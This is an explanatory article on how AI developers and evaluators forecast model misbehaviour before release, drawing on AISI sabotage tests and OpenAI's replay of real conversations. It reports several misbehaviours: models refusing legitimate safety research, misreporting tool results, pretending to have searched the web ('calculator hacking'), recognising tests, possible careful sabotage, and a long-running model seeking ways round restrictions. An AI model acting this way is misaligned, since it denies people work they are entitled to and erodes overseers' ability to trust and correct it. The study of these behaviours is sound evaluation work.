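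Under the definition, a background condition counts whether or not the model recognises it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that scores for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, differed by 24 points depending on whether the user phrased the message as a question. An evaluator who used only one kind of phrasing would have poorly forecast the level of sycophancy for users who preferred the other.

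### AISI's tests for sabotage

In another study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI tried to make its tests hard for models to recognise. It tested four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to help change or monitor an AI model, in some cases itself. It could sabotage the work by quietly doing it badly.

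Another model played the user and produced the computer system's responses. This model could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach if the tested model refused or said it was in a test.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of cases, but people reviewed some of these and found only false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help, especially with safety research they described as inappropriate or concerning.

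To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers used records of their colleagues working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They had the simulation reproduce the same tasks, then showed the Claude models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much more reliable at telling the sabotage scenarios from real records. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive nature of the tasks.

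The models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. The table shows how often they did so across all the scenarios.

| | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The models sometimes mentioned that a task might be a test without concluding that it was, and they often carried on as if the task were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so we can infer little from this.

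Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself need not invalidate the forecast. A model given an equally sensitive task in real use might also suspect a test, and so behave as it did in the simulation. This argument is reasonable as long as the real task looks no more real to the model than the simulated one did. A model that had worked at the company for weeks, and had seen its earlier suggestions take effect, might no longer doubt that the task was real.

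The researchers also acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of not being caught. The absence of sabotage is therefore stronger evidence against careless sabotage than against careful sabotage. The refusals were not confined to the tests. On at least two occasions in real use, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help AISI's own researchers with parts of their work, though these anecdotes are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

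### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem of recognisable tests by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
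3. Look through the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs. This rate is the forecast.
4. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations with the new model, and compare them with the forecast.

Researchers applied the method to three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

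They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved prohibited content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have completed an unfinished task. One of these was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

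The replays were much harder for models to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations were. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. In conventional tests of whether a model follows its intended aims, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

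### How good were the forecasts?

Across the three releases and 20 misbehaviours, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts the same for rare and common misbehaviours. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases.

OpenAI's usual tests include a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only nine of the misbehaviours. For those nine, the simulation got the direction of such changes right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

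Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a no-change forecast, which uses the previous model's rate for the new one. The evidence for GPT-5.4 did not support this. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Simple forecasts like this have also been hard to beat in social data. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

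| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
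| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best prediction was that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The no-change forecast for calculator hacking was also too low, but only by a factor of about three.

The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common. Any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. The simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

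Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A pattern like this was to be expected, because the more a rate changes, the larger the error of a no-change forecast. A developer does not know before release which group a misbehaviour will fall into. Unlike a no-change forecast, the simulation gives a warning about which rates may change and in which direction.

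The overall comparison also depended heavily on a few common misbehaviours. The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how unlikely it made the observed count, so errors about frequent misbehaviour tend to matter most. The simulation's gain on misreported tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on invented facts. Without its advantage on calculator hacking, the simulation would have scored nearly the same overall as the no-change forecast.

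Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes, one in the rates they had derived from the difficult prompts and one in the previous model's rate for invented facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison. With the wrong figure for invented facts, it had appeared to beat the no-change forecast on average, though not by enough to rule out chance. In the corrected results, the simulation still does better than the difficult prompts, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

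### Changed users or an unfaithful copy?

A replay can give a wrong forecast because the new model's users say different things from the old model's users, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by also replaying conversations from GPT-5.4's users.

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 is in real use (all figures are invented). When GPT-5.4 replays conversations from its own users, the rate is 10. The users are the same, so the replay environment must be making the rate three times too low. When it replays conversations from users of GPT-5.2, the rate is 15. The model and environment are the same in both replays, so the difference between 10 and 15 comes from the conversations. The original forecast of 15 was too low by only a factor of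 two because the GPT-5.2 conversations raised the rate, which partly offset the error from the environment.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from that used for real users, and say they have since fixed this. Nobody has yet shown in a new forecast that the fix works.

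Models recognising that they were being tested does not seem to have been the main obstacle to accurate forecasts. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in replays as in real use, yet the forecasts for GPT-5.4 could still be wrong by a factor of 21. An evaluator can remove every sign of a test and still fail to reproduce the software that the model depends on.

Tools are especially hard to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For programming work, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real record from a pair.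 It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these aids, GPT-5.4 chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

The error from changed users was small, but it was measured over a period when people's use of ChatGPT changed little. The researchers caution that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation, but the variation still suggests that forecasts should use the most recent conversations.

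### New and rare misbehaviour

A no-change forecast cannot predict a misbehaviour that the previous model never showed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that searching a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. However, they ran this search after the release, and their result concerns a single, fairly common misbehaviour.

Researchers found no new type of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They conclude that no such type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, because a type that common should have turned up about 20 times, and they assume that their search finds any type that occurs at least ten times.

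The method is unlikely to detect much rarer failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Developers can look for such failures by choosing situations likely to produce them, as conventional safety tests already do.

### A model that worked for longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

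OpenAI does not attribute this to the model recognising that it was being tested. Earlier models had stopped when they hit a technical restriction, whereas this model often kept looking for a way round it. Tests designed for models that work on short tasks can miss behaviour that appears only after hours of work. How long a model persists was thus a background condition that had varied little until OpenAI built a more persistent model.

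Replaying old conversations might not have helped either, because conversations with a model that gives up quickly contain few examples of what a persistent model does next. OpenAI based new tests on failures it had already seen, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in use. But the company also writes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

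Rankings of AI systems can also fail to carry over to new problems when nobody suspects that the systems recognised the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built AI systems for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public problems and again on hidden ones. For 20 entries that planned tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, but scores on the hidden problems were 11.3 points lower on average. For 13 entries that carried tasks out, the correlation was −0.13, though with so few entries the true figure could be anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive. Some of the fall in scores may be due to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, if teams submitted whichever version scored highest on the public problems, partly by luck.

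### What outsiders cannot check

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own models. OpenAI chose the conversations for its study, ran the simulation, built the graders and measured the outcomes. Its researchers registered their forecasts in advance and published an unfavourable result, which makes the study more credible than an ordinary company report. But outsiders can't verify the outcomes because they can't see the conversations. They also can't know whether a company has run similar studies and chosen not to publish them.

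The same graders judged both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader misses half of all invented facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues say the graders may still be imperfect. Detecting deception also often depends on the model revealing its intentions in its chain of thought, which future models may not do.

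The records also leave out many users and conversations. The ChatGPT data exclude business customers, software that connects directly to the model, conversations with attached files, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want to misuse a model may be more likely than others to opt out, which would make the measured rates of misuse too low.

AISI is independent of the companies but relies on them for access. It could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's, and AISI's deployment data came from its own staff. Anthropic's measurements of hidden test recognition require access to a model's activations, which companies with private models do not normally give to outsiders.

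Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a partial substitute for OpenAI's private records. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to their release in return for free access. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the replays also correctly showed which of two models would misbehave more often.

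Anyone who can run a model could repeat this test with WildChat, but OpenAI could calculate those error rates only because it had its own records of real use. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, and Williams and colleagues do not know whether it would predict the behaviour of other companies' models as well. Checking this would require those companies' records too.
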